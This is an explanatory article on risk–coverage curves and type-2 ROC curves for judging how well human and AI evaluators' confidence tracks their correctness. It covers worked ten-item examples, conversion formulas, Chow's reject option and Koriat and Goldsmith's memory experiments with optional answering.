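# Risk–coverage curves and type-2 ROC curves: comparing human and AI evaluators and dividing judgments between them

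## Confidence, correctness and the choice to withhold a judgment

The risk–coverage curve and the type-2 ROC curve are graphs that show how well an evaluator's confidence tracks its correctness. An evaluator is a person, an AI model or a group that judges items and can be right or wrong about them. Suppose a chatbot has answered 100 factual questions. A person and a second AI model each mark every answer true or false and give a number for how sure they are of each mark. They disagree on some answers, so whoever runs the check must decide whose verdict to use.

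The default is to use the checker with the higher overall accuracy. But that checker still makes mistakes, and the other may be right on those answers. Asking for confidence is worth the effort only if it shows where each checker is likely to be wrong, which may make it possible to do better than the default.

### Type-1 and type-2 tasks

The type-1 task is to decide whether an answer is true or false, and the type-2 task is to tell one's own correct judgments from the incorrect ones. According to *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a review of the psychological methods, type-1 statistics compare an observer's responses with the state of the world, while type-2 statistics compare the observer's confidence with whether those responses were correct. Both kinds of statistics depend on a gold label, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the evaluator, so an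 error in the gold label corrupts both.

An evaluator can be good at one task and poor at the other, but performance on the two is linked. Fleming and Lau describe a subject who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half the responses are right, but only by luck, so the subject has no information that could separate the right responses from the wrong ones. More generally, the same person's confidence separates right from wrong better on an easy task than on a hard one. Two evaluators may therefore differ on the type-2 task because one of them found the judging harder.

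Studying the type-2 task requires a confidence rating for every item, because a single overall self-assessment is ambiguous. If someone rates their own memory at 4 out of 10 and then does well on a test, the mismatch could come from modesty or from a real inability to judge their own performance.

Confidence here means any number that can rank judgments by how likely they are to be right, whether or not it comes from introspection. For a person, it can be a rating, and for a group, the share of members who voted for the verdict. For a classifier, it is often the largest probability that the model assigns to any possible answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) tests several such scores, including this one. A confidence score can also come from outside the evaluator, such as from a program that predicts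 when a model will fail.

### What happens when an evaluator may withhold

Accuracy is the share of all items that an evaluator judges correctly when it must judge every one. Say that the person in the example gets 80 of the 100 answers right, an accuracy of 80%, and labels 60 of the verdicts "sure" and 40 "unsure":

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Unsure | 24 | 16 | 40 |
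| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A threshold is the lowest confidence level at which the evaluator keeps a judgment. With the threshold at "sure", the person keeps 60 verdicts and withholds 40. The withheld items go to someone else or wait, and they don't count as errors.

Coverage is the share of all items on which the evaluator keeps its judgment, here 60%. Selective risk is the share of the kept judgments that are wrong, here 4 out of 60, or 6.7%. If the person had been required to judge every item, the risk would have been 20%. Withholding judgments therefore cut the error rate by two-thirds, but it left 40 answers unchecked, and 24 of the 40 withheld judgments were right.

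Psychologists calculate their percentages from the columns of the same table. The type-2 hit rate is the share of an evaluator's correct judgments that it keeps, which here is 56 out of 80, or 70%. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of its wrong judgments that it is confident enough to keep, which here is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

Selective risk and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both have the same four wrong verdicts in the numerator. Selective risk matters to a person about to rely on a verdict that has cleared the threshold, because it is the share of such verdicts that are wrong. The false-alarm rate describes the evaluator by measuring what share of its mistakes clear the threshold. Anyone who knows the evaluator's accuracy can calculate coverage and selective risk from the hit rate and false-alarm rate, or the reverse.

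All four quantities change with the threshold. If the person keeps the unsure verdicts too, coverage rises to 100%, selective risk returns to 20%, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate both reach 100%. A finer confidence scale allows more thresholds, and each threshold gives another point on a curve.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose the AI model judges 90 of the 100 answers correctly and reports 90% confidence in every verdict. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But its confidence can't be used to distinguish the wrong verdicts from the right ones, because it is the same for all of them. A confidence threshold of 90% or lower keeps every verdict, and a higher one keeps none. Withholding verdicts at random would reduce coverage but leave the expected selective risk at 10%.

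A person's confidence can also be poorly calibrated but still separate their correct answers from their errors. In a hypothetical example from Fleming and Lau, a woman taking a general-knowledge quiz gives each correct answer a 90% chance of being right and each error an 80% chance. She is right 60% of the time, but her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident. Even so, accepting only answers she rated at least 90% keeps all her correct answers and none of her errors, for a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of zero.

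Her problem is also much easier to fix. Anyone with a sample of her scored answers could learn to read her 90% as certainly right and her 80% as certainly wrong. Relabelling doesn't help with the AI model, because it gives every answer the same confidence. The risk–coverage curve and the type-2 ROC curve depend only on how confidence ranks the judgments, so neither would change if the quiz-taker's figures were 30% and 20%.

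Some popular scores mix the two properties. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right judgment as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The AI model gets 0.09 and the quiz-taker 0.262, although only her confidence is of any use for finding mistakes. A decomposition that Fleming and Lau take from the forecasting literature shows why. It starts from the unavoidable variance of the outcomes, adds a penalty for poor calibration, and subtracts a credit for putting right and wrong judgments in different confidence categories:

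- For the AI model, the variance is 0.09 and the other two terms are zero.
- For the quiz-taker, the variance is 0.24 and the credit is also 0.24, so the two cancel. Her entire score of 0.262 is the calibration penalty.

This mixing is one reason *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) rejects the Brier score as a measure of systems that may withhold predictions.

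Calibration still matters. One obvious way to settle disagreements between two checkers is to side with the more confident one, but that works only if both use the confidence scale in roughly the same way. If the quiz-taker says 80% and a well-calibrated colleague who disagrees says 75%, this rule picks the quiz-taker's answer, even though she is always wrong when she says 80%.

Ranking also has limits as a way to decide whose verdict to use. On the 40 answers where the person was unsure, the person got 24 right. The AI model made only ten errors in total, so it got at least 30 of those 40 right, and using its verdicts there improves on the person's work wherever its errors fall. Whether the combination also beats the AI model working alone is less clear. On the 60 answers where the person was sure, the person got 56 right and the AI model got between 50 and 60. The combination beats the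 AI model's total of 90 only if more than four of the AI model's ten errors are among those 60. Checking this requires both sets of verdicts, matched item by item, because neither checker's curve shows how many of the AI model's errors fall where the person was sure.

### Two origins

The type-2 ROC curve comes from signal detection theory, an account of how observers tell a signal from background noise. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots how often an observer correctly reports a signal against how often the observer reports one that is not there, as the observer grows more willing to say yes. Psychologists had been collecting confidence ratings since the 1880s, with mixed results. Henmon, whom Fleming and Lau quote, concluded in 1911 that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner applied signal detection theory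 to the ratings themselves, treating the observer's own correct responses as the signal, and named this the type-2 analysis. Subjects who rate everything low will show a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy however well they can tell their correct responses from their errors, whereas the type-2 ROC curve is in theory unaffected by an overall tendency to rate high or low. One shortcut summarized the type-2 data in a single number by assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal width. Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 that this was unsound, because type-2 distributions do not have that shape when the type-1 distributions do. Plotting the curve itself does not require this assumption.

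In pattern recognition, the problem arose in the design of office machines. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for a machine to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and similar documents (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Poor printing can make one numeral resemble another, so Chow allowed the machine to reject a character instead of identifying it. In a simple version, the machine compares the signal with a stored pattern for each character and rejects when the second-best match is too close to the best. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which Chow wrote at IBM, analyzes how rejecting more patterns reduces errors. Rejected patterns have to be rescanned or inspected by a person, and the machine would have read some of them correctly. In one of Chow's examples, with two partly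 overlapping classes of pattern, a machine that must always decide gets one pattern in eight wrong. To eliminate those errors, it has to reject three patterns in eight, two-thirds of which it would have read correctly.

Chow counted errors as a share of all patterns, including rejected ones. Traub and colleagues now call that quantity generalized risk. For the person in the table it is 4% (4 out of 100), compared with a selective risk of 6.7%. Chow also proved that under the best possible rejection rule, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, which avoids the slow and expensive work of finding the errors. This requires the probabilities used by the rule to be the true ones. A miscalibrated machine would give a wrong error rate, and Chow suggested comparing the computed trade-off with the observed one to test the assumptions built into the machine.

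*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the trade-off its modern form. Many researchers had already added a reject option to various types of classifier, but there was little theory about which combinations of error and rejection were achievable. El-Yaniv and Wiener treated the system as a pair of functions, one that classifies and one that selects which classifications to accept. They defined coverage and risk much as above, and named the relation between them the risk–coverage trade-off. A designer who wanted an error rate of at most 2% could use it to learn whether that was feasible and how many cases the system would have to turn away. Their diagram puts risk on the horizontal axis, whereas the usual practice now is to put coverage there.

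El-Yaniv and Wiener focused mainly on zero risk, in an idealized setting where at least one candidate classifier is perfect. The best strategy there is to accept an item only if every candidate that fits the training data gives it the same label. With infinitely many candidates, guaranteeing zero risk may require rejecting every item. This strategy does not threshold a confidence score, which they describe as the common heuristic, but thresholding has become the standard formulation. In the definition Zhou and colleagues use, a system answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Moving that threshold through a ranked list of judgments produces the risk–coverage curve, just as it produces a type-2 ROC curve.

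## Ten judgments drawn as a type-2 ROC curve and as a risk–coverage curve

Suppose a checker judges ten of the chatbot's answers and gives each verdict a different level of confidence. When the verdicts are ranked from most to least confident, those at ranks 4, 7 and 10 are wrong and the other seven are right, so the checker's accuracy, p, is 0.7. The confidence ratings are informative, since the top three verdicts are right and the last is wrong. But they are not perfect, because four right verdicts rank below the mistake at rank 4.

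Ten different confidence levels allow ten thresholds that keep at least one verdict. The strictest keeps only the verdict at rank 1, and each looser threshold adds the next-ranked verdict. The table gives the type-2 hit rate (H), the type-2 false-alarm rate (F), coverage (c) and selective risk (r) at every threshold.

| Verdicts kept | Last verdict added | H | F | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
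| 1 | right | 1/7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 2/7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 3/7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 3/7 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.250 |
| 5 | right | 4/7 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 6 | right | 5/7 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| 7 | wrong | 5/7 | 2/3 | 0.7 | 0.286 |
| 8 | right | 6/7 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| 9 | right | 1 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.222 |
| 10 | wrong | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.300 |

The two curves look so different because the denominator of r changes, while those of H, F and c are fixed. H is a fraction of the seven right verdicts, F of the three wrong ones, and c of all ten. The denominator of r is the number of verdicts kept, which grows as the threshold falls.

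### The shapes of the two curves

The type-2 ROC curve puts F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. It starts in the lower left corner, where the checker keeps nothing. Each right verdict moves it up by 1/7 and each wrong verdict moves it to the right by 1/3. The curve for the ten verdicts is a staircase. It climbs the left edge to 3/7, crosses to F = 1/3, climbs to 5/7, crosses to F = 2/3, climbs to the top and crosses to the upper right corner. It never moves down. A perfect ranking would go straight up the left edge and then along the top, while confidence unrelated to correctness would, on average, follow the diagonal. (The area under this staircase, AUROC2, is 15/21 or 0.71, because 15 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict have the right one ranked higher.)

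The risk–coverage curve has c on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines it for a finite sample as a set of points, one for each number of items kept. The last two columns of the table list these points. Each verdict now moves the curve 0.1 to the right, and whether the verdict is right or wrong determines the change in height. Risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.3, jumps to 0.25 with the first mistake, falls while the next two verdicts are right, and jumps again. Later mistakes raise the risk less, with the first adding 0.25, the second 0.12 and the third 0.08.

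Here a perfect ranking would keep the risk at zero up to a coverage of 0.7, where the checker's right verdicts run out. At any higher coverage c, the risk under any ranking is at least 1 − p/c, which is 0.125 at a coverage of 0.8. Uninformative confidence would give, on average, a flat line at 0.3.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that rejecting more items usually lowers the selective risk, but not always. Here, tightening the threshold to keep four verdicts instead of six raises the checker's risk from 0.167 to 0.25. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a task designers often face, which is to set a maximum risk and find the largest coverage that stays within it. With a maximum of 20%, the checker can keep six verdicts. Because of the sawtooth, someone who loosened the threshold one verdict at a time and stopped at the first violation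 would have kept only three.

Six verdicts with one mistake are weak evidence that the risk on new items will stay under 20%. A risk–coverage curve is always least certain at its left end, where the risk is calculated from the fewest verdicts, and here the point at a coverage of 0.1 is based on only one.

### Converting one curve into the other

A kept verdict is either right or wrong. Right verdicts make up a share p of all items and the checker keeps a fraction H of them, so verdicts that are both right and kept make up pH of all items. By the same reasoning, verdicts that are both wrong and kept make up (1 − p)F. Adding the two gives coverage:

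c = pH + (1 − p)F

Traub and colleagues use this identity in the appendix to their paper. Selective risk is the wrong part of that sum divided by the whole:

r = (1 − p)F / c

With five verdicts kept, H is 4/7 and F is 1/3. The share of all verdicts that are right and kept is 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4, and the share that are wrong and kept is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. Coverage is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and selective risk is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, as in the table.

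To go back, start from rc, the share of all items that are both kept and wrong (the generalized risk). Dividing it by the share of all verdicts that are wrong gives F. The kept and right share is (1 − r)c, and dividing that by p gives H:

F = rc / (1 − p)

H = (1 − r)c / p

At the same threshold, F = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1/3 and H = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 4/7.

Both conversions need the accuracy, p. At full coverage the selective risk is the overall error rate, 1 − p, so a complete risk–coverage curve is enough to redraw the type-2 ROC curve. A type-2 ROC curve ends in the upper right corner whatever the accuracy, so converting it to a risk–coverage curve requires someone to report the accuracy separately.

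The conversion fails in two cases. If the checker makes no mistakes, F has a denominator of zero and there is no type-2 ROC curve, though the risk–coverage curve still exists as a flat line at zero. If the threshold keeps nothing, selective risk is zero divided by zero, and some papers assign it a value by convention. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) plots the accuracy of the kept judgments against the share rejected, which is the risk–coverage curve flipped vertically and horizontally. It ends every curve at 100% accuracy, where the classifier rejects everything. This is harmless as long as nobody reads that endpoint as a finding, since a checker whose most confident verdict is wrong has a selective risk of 100% at the lowest coverage above zero.

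### Lines of equal coverage and equal risk

The formulas also have a geometric form, which makes it possible to read coverage and selective risk directly off a type-2 ROC plot. Solving the coverage formula for H gives

H = c/p − ((1 − p)/p)F

For a fixed coverage this is a straight line with a slope of −(1 − p)/p, or −3/7 for the checker. If the checker keeps five verdicts and swaps a right one for a wrong one, coverage stays at 0.5, but H falls by 1/7 and F rises by 1/3. Every set of five verdicts therefore lies on the same line, which meets the left edge at H = 5/7 and passes through the checker's actual point, F = 1/3 and H = 4/7. Greater coverage gives a parallel line higher up. The line for a coverage of 0.7 goes through the upper left corner, because at that coverage a perfect ranking would keep all seven right verdicts and no wrong ones.

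*ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) draws the same lines for ordinary ROC curves. Along each line, the share of items that a classifier labels positive is constant. The paper's running example also has ten ranked items, seven of them positive, so its lines have the same slope of −3/7.

Lines of equal risk are rays from the lower left corner. Dividing the formula for H by the formula for F gives

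H/F = ((1 − r)/r) × ((1 − p)/p)

All points with the same risk r have the same ratio of H to F, so they lie on one ray from the origin. The ray for a risk of 0.2 has a slope of 4 × 3/7 = 12/7 and passes through the point with five verdicts kept. The ray for a risk of 0.25 has a slope of 9/7 and passes through the points with four and eight verdicts kept, which are the two rows of the table with r = 0.25. Steeper rays mean lower risk. Risk is zero along the left edge of the plot, 100% along the bottom edge, and 0.3, the checker's overall error rate, along the diagonal.

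This pattern, too, has a precedent in work on other classification problems. Fürnkranz and Flach, in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, study algorithms that learn rules for picking out positive examples. One way to score a rule is by its precision, the share of the examples it picks out that are positive. They show that lines of equal precision rotate around the origin, where precision is undefined. If "positive" means "judged correctly", precision is 1 − r, so their lines are the checker's lines of equal risk.

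The two families of lines form a slanted grid over the plot. Points on or to the left of the ray with a slope of 12/7 have a risk of at most 20%. The best threshold among them is the point on the highest coverage line, which keeps six verdicts, as in the table.

### Points in between

Real confidence ratings often contain ties, which leave gaps in the curves. Suppose the checker had given the same confidence to the verdicts at ranks 4 to 7, two of which are right and two wrong. A threshold could keep three verdicts or seven, but no number in between. To keep five, the checker would have to take the top three and draw two of the tied four at random. On average, one of those two would be wrong, so the risk would average 1/5, or 0.2.

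A straight line between the two thresholds on the risk–coverage plot gives too low a risk. It runs from a risk of zero at a coverage of 0.3 to a risk of 0.286 at 0.7, so its midpoint has a risk of 0.143. The straight line on the type-2 ROC plot gives the correct risk. Its midpoint is F = 1/3 and H = 4/7, which converts to a coverage of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2.

Davis and Goadrich (2006) explain why in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. An evaluator can reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds in ROC space by choosing between them with a weighted coin. Precision doesn't change at a constant rate along that line, because its denominator changes too. In their example, precision falls from 0.5 at one threshold to 0.25 at the other, and half of that drop comes in the first fifth of the distance.

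Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, similarly notes that the common practice of joining points on a curve of error against rejection with straight lines overestimates performance. However, the straight line is too low only where risk rises with coverage, as it does across the tied verdicts; where risk falls, it is slightly too high. Plotting generalized risk against coverage avoids the problem because both quantities are fixed weighted sums of H and F, so straight lines stay straight.

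This matters most when the confidence scale is coarse. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) computes both an AUROC2 and a risk–coverage curve for each language model it tests, from the same 524 items. Its confidence score combines whether the model keeps or withdraws its answer with whether it bets on that answer, so the score has only four levels. Four levels allow at most four thresholds that keep any items. The curve runs from 100% coverage down to 10%, and the rest of it depends on how the analyst orders or averages tied items.

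### When a higher type-2 ROC curve means lower risk

If two checkers are equally accurate and the first one's type-2 ROC curve lies above the second's, a user would see fewer errors among the verdicts that the first checker keeps, at every coverage. The lines of equal coverage show why.

Because the two checkers have the same p, all points with a given coverage c lie on the same downward-sloping line for both. The upper curve can't cross this line below and to the right of where the lower curve does, because ROC curves never fall and the upper curve would then have to pass beneath the lower one. It therefore crosses at the same point or further up and to the left, where F is smaller. With c and p fixed, selective risk is F multiplied by a constant, so a smaller F means a lower risk. Conversely, at equal accuracy, if one checker's risk–coverage curve is never higher than the other's, its type-2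 ROC curve is never lower.

For example, if a checker's mistakes were at ranks 6, 8 and 10 instead of 4, 7 and 10, the type-2 ROC curve would be higher in places and nowhere lower. Selective risk would fall from 0.25 to zero at a coverage of 0.4, from 0.2 to zero at 0.5 and from 0.286 to 0.143 at 0.7, and would stay the same at the other seven thresholds.

Davis and Goadrich proved the parallel result for ROC and precision–recall curves. For fixed numbers of positive and negative items, one curve dominates another in ROC space if and only if it dominates in precision–recall space. Recall is the share of positive items that a classifier finds. If correct judgments are the positive items, recall is H and precision is 1 − r. Their proof compares the curves at equal recall, whereas the argument above compares them at equal coverage. Their conversion between the spaces fails when recall is zero,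 because precision is then zero whether the evaluator has kept one wrong judgment or two. Coverage differs between these two cases, so the conversion between ROC and risk–coverage curves still works there.

The result gives the direction of a difference but not its size. Two checkers might both be 99% accurate and keep 80% of their right verdicts, while one keeps 20% of its wrong verdicts and the other keeps 40%. They would be far apart on a type-2 ROC plot, but their selective risks would be about 0.25% and 0.5%, a gap that would matter to some users but not to many others.

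The result also doesn't help in choosing between checkers when their curves cross. A checker with mistakes at ranks 2, 9 and 10 has the same accuracy (0.7) and the same AUROC2 as the original checker. Its risk is 0.5 at a coverage of 0.2, where the original's is zero, and 0.125 at a coverage of 0.8, where the original's is 0.25. The better choice depends on how many verdicts the user needs.

Nadeem and colleagues found crossings of this kind in simulated gene-expression data with 10,000 test cases. Two standard classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and a linear support vector machine, were almost equally accurate when they had to classify every case. The support vector machine was better when both rejected between about 3% and 45% of cases, and linear discriminant analysis was better beyond that. The researchers concluded that a comparison made without rejection may not hold once rejection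 is allowed.

### When accuracies differ

The guarantee depends on both checkers having the same accuracy, p. If accuracy differs, the same point on the type-2 ROC plot can correspond to different coverages and risks. The original checker reaches H = 4/7 and F = 1/3 when it keeps five verdicts, which gives a coverage of 0.5 and a selective risk of 0.2. Suppose a checker with an accuracy of 0.9 reaches the same point. Over 210 items, it gets 189 right and keeps 108 of them, and gets 21 wrong and keeps 7 of them. Its coverage is 115/210, or about 0.55, and its selective risk is 7/115, or about 0.06.

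A rearrangement of the formula for the rays separates the two influences:

r/(1 − r) = ((1 − p)/p) × (F/H)

The left side is the odds that a kept verdict is wrong. On the right, (1 − p)/p is the odds that a verdict is wrong before any are withheld, and F/H is the factor by which withholding changes those odds. At the shared point F/H is 7/12 for both checkers, so their odds fall by the same proportion, but the odds start at 3 to 7 for one and 1 to 9 for the other.

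A large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh a much worse ranking. If the checker had also got the verdicts at ranks 7 and 10 right in the original ten, its only mistake would be at rank 4 and its accuracy would be 0.9. The type-2 ROC curve would climb only to 3/9 before crossing to the right edge, so it would lie below the original curve along its whole width. Correcting the two mistakes would therefore lower AUROC2 from 0.71 to 0.33, which is worse than chance. Selective risk, however, would be unchanged at the first six thresholds and at most half its former value at the last four.

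Both plots are correct here. The one remaining mistake ranks above six correct verdicts, but anyone who had to use the verdicts would still prefer one mistake to three.

### What each curve hides

The type-2 ROC curve doesn't show accuracy. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* describes the area under it as insensitive to the classifier's performance, which is a strength or a weakness depending on the question. A checker who is right 60% of the time and one who is right 95% of the time can have identical curves, so someone choosing between them also needs to know their accuracy.

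The risk–coverage curve reflects both a checker's accuracy and how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose one checker has an accuracy of 0.9 and assigns confidence at random. Its expected selective risk is 0.1 at every coverage. Another checker, with an accuracy of 0.7, could also reach a risk of 0.1 at half coverage by keeping 64% of its right verdicts and only 17% of its wrong ones. The two then have the same risk at half coverage, although only the second checker's confidence helps identify its mistakes. At full coverage, the first checker's risk is still 0.1, while the second's rises to 0.3. Studies that report risk at only one coverage don't show how it changes along the curve.

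In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) avoid risk–coverage curves because of this mixing and use measures taken from the type-2 ROC curve instead. They compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets to find which best flagged a classifier's mistakes. One method averages the predictions of several models, and such an ensemble is typically more accurate than a single model. It could therefore have a lower risk–coverage curve even if its confidence score were no better at flagging mistakes, which would make the score look better than it is.

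Traub and colleagues take the opposite view of what an evaluation should reward. They argue that withholding is meant to prevent undetected errors, which a system can do by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. They also point out that the choice of confidence score generally affects the underlying classifier, so judging the score in isolation can miss part of its effect. Their view is reasonable for a user who will rely on the kept verdicts and only needs the risk to be low. The opposing view is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether an evaluator recognizes its own mistakes, and who therefore has to measure error detection separately from accuracy.

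Even for the researcher, the type-2 ROC curve is only a partial solution, because its shape still varies with the difficulty of the task. According to *How to measure metacognition*, Galvin and colleagues showed mathematically that AUROC2 depends both on how well an observer can tell the two kinds of item apart and on how strongly the observer favors one answer. Later experiments supported this. One remedy is to adjust the task's difficulty until everyone performs about equally well before comparing AUROC2. When accuracy is equal, a higher type-2 ROC curve also guarantees a lower risk–coverage curve.

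## Memory experiments in which people could decline to answer

A witness in court can say "I don't remember", but traditional memory experiments gave people little reason to withhold a doubtful answer. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) developed a method for studying how people use the option not to answer. The method yields the data for both a risk–coverage curve and a type-2 ROC curve, although they drew neither.

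Each person received two scores. Quantity is the share of all questions that the person answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of the person's volunteered answers that are correct. Suppose five people were present at an event and a witness names three of them and no one else. Quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, quantity stays at 60% and accuracy falls to 75%.

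The accuracy score equals 1 − r and the quantity score equals pH, so dividing the quantity score by the accuracy score gives coverage. When people must answer every question, both scores equal p.

### The procedure

In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. Some wrote their own answers (recall) and the others picked from five options (recognition). On the first pass they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and state the chance that each answer was right.

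They then took the same test again and could leave questions blank without penalty. One group was scored on a random sample of 15 questions and won 1 shekel, about 50 cents, for each right answer and lost 1 shekel for each wrong one. The other group was scored on every answer they gave and won 1 shekel for each right answer but lost 10 for each wrong one. Nobody had to pay if their losses exceeded their winnings.

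Without the first pass, an experimenter can't tell how many of the blank questions a student would have answered correctly. Comparing the two passes also shows the source of any improvement in accuracy. Only 1.1% of answers differed between them, so students who became more accurate did so by screening their answers, not by remembering more.

### The threshold that the payoffs imply

Suppose a right answer gains g, a wrong one loses ℓ and a blank is worth nothing. If an answer has a probability q of being right, volunteering it is worth qg − (1 − q)ℓ on average. This is positive when

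q > ℓ / (g + ℓ)

The threshold is 1/2 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, and 10/11, or about 0.91, when the penalty is ten times the reward. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The threshold applies to the least certain answer worth volunteering. The volunteered answers as a whole should be correct more often, so an accuracy of 75% or 80% is compatible with a threshold of 0.5.

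The ten ranked verdicts from the previous section, with mistakes at ranks 4, 7 and 10, show how much the stakes can affect the number worth keeping. If a mistake loses as much as a correct verdict gains, the checker does best by keeping the top nine, seven right and two wrong, for a net gain of 5. If a mistake loses ten times as much, the checker does best by keeping only the top three.

Chow's rule for character-reading machines is the same rule written in terms of losses. The machine rejects a pattern when its best guess is too unlikely to be right. Suppose a rejection has a loss of R, an error has a loss of E, and a correct reading has no loss. If the best guess has probability q of being right, accepting it gives an average loss of (1 − q)E. The machine should therefore accept when (1 − q)E < R, or q > 1 − R/E.

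The students' payoffs can be put in Chow's terms by measuring how far each outcome falls short of a right answer. A student who leaves a blank forgoes the gain, so R = g. A student who answers wrongly also incurs the loss, so E = g + ℓ. Chow's threshold becomes 1 − g/(g + ℓ) = ℓ/(g + ℓ). With the ten-shekel penalty, a blank costs 1 shekel and an error costs 11, so the threshold is again 10/11.

Both versions give a withheld item a fixed value. If the item instead goes to a second evaluator, who judges it correctly with probability a under the same payoffs, the comparison is between qg − (1 − q)ℓ and ag − (1 − a)ℓ. The first is larger whenever q > a, so the first evaluator should keep the item whenever it is more likely than the second to be right, however large the penalty for errors.

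### What the students did

On the first pass, students got 46.7% of the questions right in recall and 63.5% in recognition. The table shows the second pass. The threshold in the last column is an estimate of the stated confidence at which students began to volunteer answers.

| Test and penalty | Coverage | Quantity | Accuracy score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, lose 1 | 50% | 38.0% | 76.4% | 0.50 |
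| Recall, lose 10 | 43% | 38.5% | 88.1% | 0.80 |
| Recognition, lose 1 | 55% | 47.3% | 84.4% | 0.71 |
| Recognition, lose 10 | 47% | 43.6% | 91.1% | 0.88 |

In recall with equal stakes, the option to leave blanks cut selective risk from about 53% to 24%, and students still volunteered about four-fifths of their right answers. The larger penalty reduced risk further, and quantity in recall didn't fall, but the students who faced that penalty happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for that difference across both kinds of test, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised the accuracy score from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%.

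The extra accuracy came with a relatively large loss of quantity, and their simulation shows why. It assumes a perfectly calibrated person whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On a continuous scale with a threshold of t, this person keeps a share 1 − t of the answers, and the average kept answer has a probability (1 + t)/2 of being right. Selective risk is (1 − t)/2, half the coverage, so the risk–coverage curve is a straight line. Quantity, the product of coverage and the accuracy score, is (1 − t²)/2.

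Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increases the accuracy score from 50% to 75% and lowers quantity by 12.5 points. Raising it again to 0.91 adds another 20 points of accuracy but lowers quantity by a further 29 points. Quantity falls more the second time because most of the answers the person then drops are right, whereas most of those dropped earlier were wrong.

Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold as the confidence level that best reproduced the student's decisions to answer or leave a blank. These thresholds accounted for 92% of the decisions. They averaged 0.61 with equal stakes and 0.84 with the larger penalty, while the ideal values were 0.50 and 0.91. Thresholds were therefore higher with the larger penalty, but not by as much as they should have been. The method tends to overestimate thresholds, so students who faced the larger penalty were probably even further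 below 0.91 than the average suggests. One likely reason they fell short is that nobody had to pay a net loss, which made the penalty less severe than it looked.

### Questions that produce confident mistakes

The students' confidence separated right from wrong answers well. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this with a correlation called gamma. Among all pairs of a right and a wrong answer that differ in confidence, gamma is the share in which the right answer got higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong answer did. It averaged 0.87 in recall and 0.68 in recognition.

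*New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) shows that, without ties, gamma is twice the area under the type-2 ROC curve (AUROC2) minus one. These averages would therefore correspond to AUROC2 values of about 0.94 and 0.84. Tied ratings inflate gamma, so the true areas are probably somewhat lower. In one of the paper's examples, sorting the same ratings into two bins instead of ten raises gamma from 0.904 to 0.932.

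The second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a poor predictor of accuracy. Thirty students answered 90 questions in recall format, with equal stakes on the voluntary pass. Thirty of the questions were deceptive. For example, many people confidently name Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. Another thirty were ordinary, and the last thirty were so difficult that people seldom thought of any answer.

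People got far fewer of the deceptive questions right, which alone could have explained a worse result. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore combined 12 ordinary questions with 18 difficult ones so that p was nearly the same as on the deceptive questions. The last three columns of the table are approximate because they come from applying the conversion formulas to group averages.

| Questions | p | Quantity | Accuracy score | c | H | F |
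|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 22.3% | 75.0% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary and difficult | 11.2% | 8.6% | 63.0% | 14% | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 7.6% | 21.0% | 36% | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The students volunteered about a third of their wrong answers to the deceptive questions and a tenth of their wrong answers to the ordinary ones. Gamma was 0.26 for the deceptive questions and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. At equal stakes, a student with an accuracy score of 21% would lose about 21 shekels for every 100 deceptive questions, and would have done better to leave them all blank.

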